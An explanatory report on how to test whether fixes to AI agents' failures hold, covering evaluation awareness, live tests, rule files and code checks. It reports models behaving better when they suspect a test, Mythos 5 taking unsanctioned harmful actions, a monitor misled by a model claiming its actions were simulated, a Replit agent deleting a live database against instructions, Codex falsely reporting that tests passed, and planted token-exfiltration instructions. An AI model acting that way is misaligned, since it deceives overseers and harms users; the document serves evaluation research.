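Many models write out their reasoning, so an evaluator can compare the runs where the reasoning mentions that the conversation may be a test with the runs where it doesn't. Suppose the new refund agent's reasoning mentions this in 150 of the 200 test conversations, and the agent makes four forbidden promises in total. If all four fall in the other 50 conversations, the failure rate there is still 8%, and recognition probably explains the improvement. If only one does, the rate is 2% in both groups, which points to a real fix. Two hundred conversations are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, because 4 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from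 3% to 19%, and 1 in 50 with a true rate up to about 10%.

The conversations with and without suspicion may also differ in other ways. If the agent is more suspicious of blatant customer requests, the conversations without suspicion will contain subtler ones. A fair comparison would then require running the old version on those same conversations.

Anthropic did something similar in its simulated exercise. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, the model reasoned as if the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to take severe actions when they did. The lower rate of severe actions among runs with the same stated belief is some evidence of better training. But believing that a target is fake is different from suspecting that one's own conduct is being tested, and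 it is the second that would make a model behave better.

A high failure rate is also hard to interpret if the model believes the scenario is fake. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two earlier ones. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly said that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently with real targets. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because models also make this claim when it is false. They cite an OpenAI figure that a model's reasoning referred to being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

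A split also misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. To look for unstated beliefs in the record of its incident, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of them the tool's output described something real. The output can be made up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

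### Changing the suspicion itself

An experiment can raise or lower a model's suspicion that it is being tested and measure how its behavior changes. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) used a task built to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

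Without the added line, the newer model appears to have improved by 23 points. But its rate also depends heavily on whether a test is mentioned, so part of that improvement could come from the model recognizing that the task looked like a test even without the line. On a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 did cheat. The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well. Another set of runs with a reminder that doesn't mention testing would help separate these effects.

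Researchers can also use activation steering, the method behind PatchBench's patches, to reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They would find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies this suspicion, weaken it while the model works, and check whether the failures return. Any change to a model's internals can make it behave worse, so the experiment needs a control, such as a random change of the same size. If the failures return when the suspicion pattern is weakened but not when the random change is made, recognition of the test was suppressing them.

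Reading these signals is easier than altering them, but it gives less information. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models. In 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction. The 43% alone isn't enough to correct a failure rate for test recognition, because the correction requires the rate at which the model would have failed if it hadn't recognized the test.

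### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct check is to compare the same model version's failure rates in tests and in real use. If the model fails less often in tests because it recognizes them, its failure rate should be higher in real use. A gap can also have other causes, as OpenAI found when its replay software distorted some of the rates it measured.

Nobody can responsibly run this comparison for attacks on outsiders. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 9 of 43 runs, but AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so there is no comparable figure for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

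Even where failures are safe to count, a model's reasoning can mislead the system that counts them. Anthropic used a monitor, a language model that reviews records of other models' work, to check the record of its Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated led it to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in an incident with an unreleased Anthropic model, the monitor probably caught the attack only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. A team that counts failures in real use may therefore need to score each record both with and without the reasoning.

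## Does the failure come back in real use?

In the month before the refund patch went live, the agent's maker found 12 forbidden promises in customers' conversations. In the month after, with the same traffic, it found 5. If the patch had no effect, each of the 17 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either month. As in McNemar's test, the two-sided *p*-value is twice the chance of 5 or fewer heads in 17 coin flips, or about 0.14. The drop would have been statistically significant if the second month's count had been 3 or fewer.

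### What to count

Whether a failure has come back depends on what counts as the same kind of failure. Each of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's documentation checks stopped the pattern it described, but outdated statements kept appearing in other forms. Every check was therefore a success if only the exact pattern counts as the failure, but not if any outdated statement does. As with scoring, the maker should settle the definition before seeing any results.

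Software can check automatically whether a failure has come back. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that groups failures by a fixed signature, such as the error message. After a repair goes live, the system looks for the same signature in new records, and a match can reopen the investigation. This method applies the same test every time, but it misses a repeated mistake that produces a different message.

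*DeepEdu-F* (2026) uses a looser definition. A model converts each failure's description and diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and two failures count as related if the similarity of their lists exceeds 0.8. In a run of 500 tasks, 115 of the agent's 142 failures (81%) were followed by a related failure, even though the agent adapted as it went. This percentage depends on the threshold. It also doesn't show whether the adaptation helped, because that would take a second run without it.

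The maker also has to count how often the failure could have occurred. Suppose customers asked for forbidden refunds 150 times in the first month, and failures fell from 12 that month to 5 the next. If customers asked 150 times again in the second month, the failure rate fell from 8% to 3.3%. If they asked only 75 times, it fell only to 6.7%, and the patch may have done almost nothing. If they asked 300 times, it fell to 1.7%, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop (*p* < 0.01).

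The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found 35 of the 118 failures in his six-week record through two audits he ran on 14 October 2026. The number of complaints is no more reliable, because customers may get tired of complaining.

One solution is to check a random sample of the same size each time. *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (2026) did this in a two-week test that randomly divided about 200,000 users between two versions of a search service. The new version added written guidelines and information about the inventory. The researchers audited 500 randomly chosen searches from each group. Among the audited searches for things the service didn't have, bad results fell from 45 of 128 to 14 of 125, a drop of 24 percentage points (95% interval 14 to 34). The test can't separate the effects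 of the guidelines and the inventory information, but the drop can't be due to the researchers looking harder for bad results in one group.

### Why a fix from last week can't count as a cure

The rule of three also applies after a fix. A period without incidents is weak evidence that the fix worked unless about three or more would otherwise have occurred. If incidents arrive at random and *m* would be expected without the fix, the chance of seeing none after a useless fix is e⁻ᵐ, or 37% when one is expected and 5% when three are. A failure that used to happen once a month has a 79% chance of not recurring in the first week after a useless fix. That chance takes three months to fall to 5%.

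Even three months is long enough only if the maker knows the old rate well. Going from three incidents in the previous three months to none gives a *p*-value of 0.25. It takes six incidents before and none after to get below 0.05. If a bad month prompted the fix, the estimate of the old rate may also be too high, and incidents might have fallen without the fix (regression to the mean).

The length of the follow-up can change the result, so the maker should choose it in advance. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) randomly assigned customers to an old support bot or a newly trained agent and counted how many contacted support again:

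| Time since first contact | Old bot | New agent | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | 14% |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | 15% |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | 7% |

More customers returned to the new agent than to the old bot between the second and fifth days. The new agent had probably only delayed some of the contacts it seemed to have prevented.

A team with many fixes will have followed some for longer than others. Suppose it has made 20 fixes, and 4 of the failures return within a week. Of the other 16 fixes, 8 are only a week old. The remaining 8 have two weeks of records, and 2 more failures return in the second week. Dividing 6 by 20 gives a recurrence rate of 30%, which is too low because it assumes that none of the week-old fixes will fail in their second week. Leaving those fixes out gives 6 of 12, or 50%, which is too high because it ignores their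 first week without a failure. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when they have followed patients for different lengths of time, multiplies the share of fixes that hold in each week: 16/20 × 6/8 = 60%. So the estimated two-week recurrence rate is 40%, assuming that recent fixes are about as good as older ones.

### A record of 118 failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger is a rare attempt to record whether an agent's failures came back. He searched his project's change history, logs, audit reports and diary up to 15 October 2026. A failure counted as "recurred" if the same kind happened again after the fix, and as "did not" only if at least seven days had passed without one:

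| Kind of failure | Recurred | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Software or provider failure | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronization conflict | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 39 | 8 | 71 |

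Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 (83%) recurred. That figure is probably too high, because a failure could count as recurred the day after its fix but counted as gone only after a week without recurring. Another 71 failures had unknown outcomes. With these included, the recurrence rate would be 33% if none came back and 93% if all did. For 53 of the 71, the study ended less than seven days after the fix. These presumably include the 35 outdated-documentation failures with unknown outcomes, since the big audit took place the day before the study ended. For the other 18, the records contained no evidence either way.

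The 39 recurrences can't all be counted as failed fixes, because the table doesn't separate the 57 cases in which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi only corrected the damaged document from the 61 in which he changed a rule, code or configuration. The eight apparent successes are also weak evidence, because a failure that was never frequent could go seven days without recurring by chance.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded the failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged recurrence again for a random sample of 30 without seeing the first labels. The two agreed on 22. Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In all eight disagreements, one model answered "unknown" and the other gave a definite answer, citing evidence from the records. The models agreed on all 11 failures where both gave a definite answer.

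Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls his results exploratory. They come from one project, and he designed it, wrote most of the fixes and settled the coding disagreements himself. The ledger also omits mistakes that he corrected in conversation without logging. If any of these were recurrences, the ledger makes the fixes look more effective than they were.

### What else changed at the same time

A before-and-after count of failures includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including the model. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find misbehavior in coding agents' runs at Meta. The agents failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, but they got stuck in loops more often with Opus (3.6% of runs) than with Sonnet (2.2%). If a team had added a rule about following instructions on the day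 it switched from Sonnet to Opus, the rule would have seemed to remove almost 30% of those failures even if it had no effect, while a rule against loops would have seemed to increase them by about two-thirds.

Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. When Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, the median variation while one model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next. They note that OpenAI also updated the system message during those periods, so some of the variation may have come from deliberate changes.

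Users also react to failures. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, argues that people who see a model do badly at a task may stop giving it that task. Customers who lost money on a false promise might phone the airline next time, and incidents would then fall without any fix. Counting refund requests rather than complaints would reveal that customers had switched.

An interrupted time series accounts for a trend that began before the fix. Suppose forbidden promises fell by one each week, from 14 to 9 in the six weeks before the patch and from 8 to 3 in the six weeks after it. The totals are 69 and 33, and the coin-flip test gives a *p*-value below 0.001, even though the patch changed nothing. With an interrupted time series, the maker extends the earlier trend past the date of the patch and checks whether the later counts fall below it or begin to drop faster. This takes many weeks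 of data and still can't separate the effect of the patch from that of a model upgrade on the same day. To help with that, the maker can track a second series, such as wrong answers about baggage, which the patch doesn't address. If those fell just as sharply, something other than the patch was probably responsible.

A long series of measurements can also reveal a failure that returns with a later model. In OpenAI's weekly data, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped after the company retired the Nerdy personality. They rose again with GPT-5.5, even though that model never had the personality. A follow-up that ended before GPT-5.5's release would have made the improvement look lasting.

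### Running both versions at once

The maker can avoid most of these problems by running both versions over the same weeks. A gradual rollout does this for a while and also limits the harm if the new version is worse. If the new version goes to one country first, differences between countries can look like effects of the fix. Assigning versions at random removes that problem, apart from chance differences. Assigning by user is better than assigning by conversation, because a customer who has dealt with one version may behave differently with the other.

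Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe a staged test at Airbnb. The company's support assistant often offered to connect users to a human when it didn't need to. In the old version, one model both decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model makes the decision, including whether to involve a human, and a smaller model writes the reply. Airbnb first ran both versions on recorded requests while users saw only the old replies. It then randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old version and 1,346 to the new one:

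| Share of responses | Old version | New version | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to connect the user to a human | 9.56% | 2.49% | −8.1 to −5.8 |
| Sends the user to a human on request | 5.60% | 3.08% | −4.1 to −0.9 |

This is strong evidence that the tracked behavior became rarer in real use. The benefit to users is less clear. The share of cases that actually reached a human hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the new version wasn't withholding help. The share of users who solved their problem without a human rose by 5.1 points, but the interval ran from −2 to +12 points. False promises did not become rarer on the recorded requests, where classifiers flagged them in 1.2% of replies from each version.

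Random assignment shows that the new version caused the change, but not which part of the version was responsible. Besides the separate decision step, Zhao and colleagues had changed the prompts, the training and the software that runs the models. They attribute the drop in unnecessary offers to the decision step because the same drop appeared when both versions handled identical recorded requests. But the versions also differed in other ways in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a test that changed only the decision step.

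Meta's *Wink* experiment shows how much a control group can matter. Wink watches a coding agent and, when it detects misbehavior, inserts a message telling the agent how to correct it. In 91% of the 5,194 runs that received one such message, a language model judged that the agent had recovered, meaning that it made progress and didn't repeat the misbehavior in the next 15 steps. But some agents would have recovered without the message, and Nanda and colleagues mention cases where the agent recovered before a delayed message arrived.

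They also randomly split live traffic in half for 15 days and turned Wink on for only one half. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative reduction of 4.2% (*p* = 0.0096). Engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. In a smaller comparison, Wink's detector flagged misbehavior in 18.6% of its checks when Wink only watched and in 15.1% when Wink also sent messages, a reduction of about a fifth. The *p*-value for that comparison was 0.00003, assuming repeated checks of the same run are independent. If their correlation were 0.5, the *p*-value would be about 0.02.

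These percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Failed tool calls include many isolated errors that Wink was never meant to prevent. Still, a team that saw only the 91% figure would probably have expected a much larger benefit than engineers got.

A randomized test can also favor the worse version if users respond to what they see. In Hannah Li's constructed example, two models each produce usable drafts for 90% of routine emails, but the new model does so for 70% of difficult emails, compared with 30% for the old one. The new model's routine emails are also more often excellent, which encourages most of its users to try something difficult next, while most users of the old model stay with routine requests. On these next requests, 72% of the new model's drafts are usable, compared with 83% of the old one's. Replaying the same requests through both models would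 favor the new one. Both results are correct, but the replay holds requests fixed while the randomized test lets them change, so Li recommends reporting results for each kind of request along with how often users made it.

Live tests also need a lot of traffic. If one conversation in ten contains a request for a forbidden refund, detecting the patch's effect takes about 2,170 conversations per version. At 100 conversations a day, split equally between the two versions, that takes about six weeks.

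### Rules written after each incident

Some systems try to prevent recurrence by writing a new rule whenever something goes wrong. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built one for three kinds of agent. After an incident, the agent cleans up the damage and writes a rule describing the kind of plan that led to it. From then on, the system checks each new plan against the rules and blocks any that match. In simulated tests, the researchers ran the same tasks three times, starting with no rules:

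| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Works in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Xiao and colleagues report that recurrence was significantly higher when they switched rule-writing off, but they give counts only for runs with it on. The main evidence is therefore the comparison with the first round, which is fairly convincing for the first two agents. They reran every task in each round, including those that had gone well, so regression to the mean can't explain a drop from 54 incidents to 6.

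However, the researchers tested the rules on the same tasks that had produced them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules would work on new ones. The tasks were also chosen to be risky, and a rule that blocked every plan would have brought the incidents to zero too. One of the rules blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders, even though such copying would sometimes be harmless. The researchers found no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but they counted only tasks wrongly flagged as incidents and didn't count safe plans that the rules blocked.

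### What public records show

Most companies don't publish how often their agents fail, so outsiders depend on public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry: Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses made public from 2022 to September 2026. The registry has a field for the remedy but none for whether the failure came back. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed.

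Counting similar records wouldn't fill the gap. The registry merges reports of the same event, and a campaign of attacks can be a single record. The total also depends on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself, 75 come mainly from one security researcher's website. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report safeguards that worked, and say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or how well safeguards work.

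They recommend using the registry to find situations that tests leave out. In 92 of its records, something went wrong without any attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security test, involve one. In one of those 92 records, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A developer could build a test from that record, but couldn't learn from the registry how many sessions similar agents have completed since then or how many ended the same way.

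## How often do prompt fixes work when someone measures them?

A single written instruction often changed a specific behavior a great deal in experiments that counted how often it occurred. Adding a whole file of rules usually made no clear difference to how many tasks agents completed. Researchers chose the rules in these experiments, so we can't infer what share of prompt fixes work in real products. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because many of their rule files are public and programs can score much of their work.

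### Do agents follow a written instruction?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a very simple rule. A rule file told Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". In 50 sessions without the file, none of 524 functions had the comment. In 50 sessions with it, 67.7% of 529 functions did. The instruction clearly worked, but the agent still left the comment out of about a third of the functions.

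Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan also varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. With the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, average compliance stayed between about 60% and 68% as each of these changed, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom lowered compliance by 5.9 points. The 95% interval for that drop extends to nearly 12 points, so the data don't support McMillan's conclusion that effects above about 6 points can be ruled out.

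The task affected compliance more than the file did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.944 on average, which would lower compliance from 80% to 69% after ten functions. McMillan noticed this trend only while analyzing the data, and one of the three longer tasks had no steady decline. The trend fits Anthropic's finding that a reminder stopped Mythos 5 more often when it came directly before the model's next action.

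Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested a one-sentence fix for a more realistic failure, in which agents follow instruction files that have gone out of date. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still listed version 18. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. The fix was a sentence telling agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation. Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, twice with that sentence and twice without it.

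The sentence raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%, or 87.2 points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). It also stopped a more harmful behavior. Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, and in none of its runs with it. In 17 of those 20 runs, the project's original tests then failed.

| Study and model | Behavior counted | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
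|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Functions with the comment | 0% | 67.7% |
| McMillan, Sonnet 4.6 on a larger project | Functions with the comment | 0% | 56.7% |
| McMillan, Claude Opus 4.6 | Functions with the comment | 0% | 54.9% |
| McMillan, Claude Opus 4.7 | Functions with the comment | 0% | 82.0% |
| Xu and Wu, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Choices that match existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
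| Xu and Wu, GPT-6 Sol | Choices that match existing code | 0.8% | 88.3% |

Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so its higher figure may not be due to the model.

Xu and Wu attribute their result to how agents receive text. The model receives the rule file as an instruction and the existing code as tool output. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text on a malicious web page can't redirect an agent. An outdated rule therefore outranks the current code, and the added sentence works because it is an instruction too. The results fit this explanation but don't isolate the cause. A stricter test would be to also put the same sentence in a file that the agent opens with a tool, where it should have much less effect.

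The sentence could also do harm that this experiment couldn't detect, because the rule file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. Teams often write a rule because they want to stop doing what their existing code does, and an agent with this sentence in its instructions might ignore such a rule. Before adopting the sentence, a team should also test it on projects where the rule file is right and the code is old.

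Both studies ran the agents without the instruction, which is essential because an agent may do what a rule requires without being told to. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, labels each of its 642 rules by whether it matches or opposes what a model does unprompted.

### Do rule files make agents better at their work?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 300 issues from popular Python projects and 138 from less-known ones whose developers had written rule files. The agents followed the files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But the developers' files raised the share of solved issues by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a gain of about 6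 points. Files written by language models slightly lowered the share. The model-written files raised costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%, as agents ran more tests and searched more of the code.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, report a much larger gain. They chose 58 issues that Claude Code had solved in one or two of three attempts without rules. In a new run without rules, it solved 50.0% of them. It solved 63.8% both with a set of recommended practices and with rules drawn at random from public files. All seven kinds of rule file did better than no file, which the researchers take as evidence that the presence of rules matters more than their content.

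An unlucky run without rules would explain this just as well. All seven comparisons use that run, so they aren't independent, although the study's significance test (*p* = 0.008) assumes they are. In the next experiment, the agent without rules averaged 60.3% over three runs on the same 58 issues. Two of the seven rule files scored above that average, one matched it and four scored below it.

The study's title comes from another experiment, which started with 18 rules and removed one at a time on 35 issues. Removing any of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than 5 points. Removing any of four others, all positive instructions such as "follow code style", raised it by more than 5 points. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites this as a result about standalone rules, but each of the three prohibitions helped as part of a larger set.

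Only one of these changes was individually significant. Without the rule against refactoring unrelated code, the agent solved seven fewer issues (*p* = 0.016), but this result would not remain significant after correction for 18 tests. The pattern also disappears if only changes above 10 points count. When the researchers gave the agent each rule alone, the ban on new dependencies was among the worst, although it was one of the three helpful prohibitions. With only that rule, the agent failed on 4 of 17 issues that it usually solved, where chance alone would produce about two failures. The experiment therefore gives little support to the advice to prefer prohibitions. It also counted solved issues rather than forbidden actions, so it doesn't show how well prohibitions prevent the actions they forbid.

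*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) reports a case where the content of the rules clearly mattered. Four coding agents worked on small programming projects with no rule file, a 278-word rule file meant to prevent common bugs, or a neutral file of the same length. Dhuri then ran tests the agents couldn't see. With the rules, three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex scored 100% with the neutral file.

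Two of the rules conflicted. One required the agent to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a repeated request from counting twice. Another told it to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Codex added them, which made its programs fail the hidden tests. As with the length limit in Claude Code, following an instruction made the agent's work worse. Yet in 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, even though fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. It had run its own tests, which matched its reading of the rules. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps come from four projects, so it's unclear how often Codex would resolve the conflict this way.

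| Study | Tasks | Instructions added | Change in success (points) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 300 issues, four agents | File written by a model | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138 issues, four agents | File written by a model | −2 | 0.37 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138 issues, four agents | Developers' own file | +2.4 | 0.21 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58 issues, one agent | Recommended practices | +13.8 | 0.12 |
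| Zhang and colleagues | 58 issues, one agent | Random public rules | +13.8 | 0.08 |
| Dhuri | 56 pairs of runs, four agents | Rules against common bugs | −7.7 (−1.3 without Codex) | not reported |

A rule file can still be worth having if it saves time. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without each project's rule file. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell 17%. Both reductions were statistically significant. The median total token count, which includes the text the agent read, barely changed.

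This seems to conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, even though both studies used Codex with closely related models. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and only rule files that described the project's structure and conventions. On a small task, such a description might let the agent skip a search. They also didn't test whether the code was correct. They checked 50 of the results, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, so some of the time saved could have come from less thorough work.

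### Replacing a written rule with a code check

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in instruction files into programs that block forbidden commands or report violations to the agent, which then has up to five rounds to correct them. On 300 software issues, 67.0% of final results had no violations when the agent only read the rules, compared with 88.3% when the programs enforced them.

That comparison favors the programs because they also did the scoring. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the programs had flagged in existing code and judged 82.8% of them to be real. An agent that changed harmless code to satisfy a mistaken check would count as more compliant. Some of the improvement was also guaranteed, since an agent can't run a command that a program blocks.

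The projects' own tests give more independent evidence. With the checks, the agent solved 22 issues that it had failed with written rules alone, and failed 9 that it had solved without them (*p* = 0.031). Extra attempts probably don't explain the gain. A version that got up to five rounds of general criticism from a language model instead of the checks solved 157 issues, compared with 159 with written rules alone. The gain seems to have come from the checks' precise error messages.

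A code check also works when the model ignores or misses an instruction. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project had a written ban on em-dashes in cover letters, but 2 of 12 drafts by two older Claude models still contained one. A code check was in place for one of those two drafts and rejected it, and the agent then removed the em-dash. In 74 recorded sessions of ordinary work, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that his guard against destructive commands blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared project history.

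Dhuri set out to compare a file of written rules with a code check. Three agents met temptations such as a forbidden route to a service or a planted instruction to send out a password-like token. For most of these, the code check, a program called a gate, blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried something forbidden three times without the rule file and twice with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. Because of a mistake in the script, Dhuri never tested the rule file without the gate for three of the four kinds of temptation. The study therefore shows that the gate worked, but not whether the rules would have been enough without it.

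One of Dhuri's secondary results suggests that written rules may have some effect on such behavior. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the project. In five runs with the file, no found token reached the service, although the gate blocked an attempt in one of them.

Many rules can't be turned into code checks. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules for coding agents. It examined 31 rules, and for 19 of them, a program couldn't reliably tell from the agent's visible actions whether the agent had followed the rule. Eight of the other 12 produced checks that passed every validation case. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how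 close the match had to be. Developers could write their own checks for some of the rest, but until they do, those rules work only if the model follows them. The refund agent has the same problem, because a program can block an unauthorized payment much more easily than an unauthorized promise.

A written rule is a reasonable choice when the model can easily tell that the rule applies, no other instruction conflicts with it, and an occasional failure does little harm. A missing comment in a third of the functions may be tolerable. When a failure would be severe, even a very effective rule can leave too much risk. In AISI's replay of the attack by Mythos 5, a direct prohibition stopped most runs but not all. In such cases, a written rule can reduce how often a code check has to act, but it shouldn't replace the check.

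### Two OpenAI patches without published counts

OpenAI's two best-known prompt patches have no published before-and-after count. One was a new system message meant to make GPT-4o less sycophantic, which came a day before OpenAI began withdrawing the faulty model. After the withdrawal, outsiders had both versions of the message but couldn't measure its effect without the model.

Codex's instruction against mentioning goblins is easier to test. OpenAI had counted such words in ChatGPT, where the use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched. But OpenAI doesn't report how often Codex mentioned creatures with or without the instruction.

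OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the line removed, so that users could "let the creatures run free". Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could therefore give the same requests to the versions with and without the line and count the mentions of creatures. If mentions fell from 5% of replies to 1%, about 280 replies per version would usually be enough to detect the change. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction as allowing creatures when they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", so a program that counted every goblin would wrongly record a failure when a user had asked about goblins.

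### When a rule outlives its need

Teams add rules after failures, but no similar event leads them to remove rules. In a survey of 99 practitioners that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, 78% of developers said they changed rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. His own project's instructions grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He then cut them by about a third, but three weeks later they had grown again by 27%.

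A newer model may no longer make the mistake that a rule was written to prevent. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay, Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't quote the reversed decision even without the rule against it. Dhuri's rule file contained nearly the same text that had reduced bugs in Dhuri's earlier experiment, where models wrote code in a single reply. In the new study, the agents made none of the bugs that Dhuri checked for, even without the file, so the rules had no failures to prevent, but they still did harm when Codex used them.

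Length alone is a weak reason to delete rules. McMillan found no clear loss of compliance in files of up to 500 lines, and Zhang and colleagues found no decline in solved issues with up to 50 rules. Outdated and conflicting rules did much more damage in the experiments by Xu and Wu and by Dhuri. A team with limited time should look first for rules that no longer match the project or that contradict each other.

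Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes storing the task that triggered each failure, so that a team can find rules a new model no longer needs. After an upgrade, the team would run that task without the rule and retire the rule if it no longer changes the outcome. His three runs per version are far too few to show whether a rule still changes the outcome.

The number of runs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a ban on em-dashes is removed and turns out to be necessary, someone can put it back after the next bad letter. The airline may prefer to keep a harmless sentence in the refund agent's prompt rather than pay for the thousands of conversations needed to show that it's unnecessary.

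## How well do fine-tuning corrections hold up when tested?

An engineer can test a prompt patch by deleting it and running the old version again. A fine-tuning correction cannot be deleted this way, because training spreads its effect over weights that also hold everything else the model has learned. If the maker of the refund agent trains the model to stop promising forbidden refunds, it can run a version without the fix only if it kept the old weights or trains another model without the correction.

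### Comparing checkpoints

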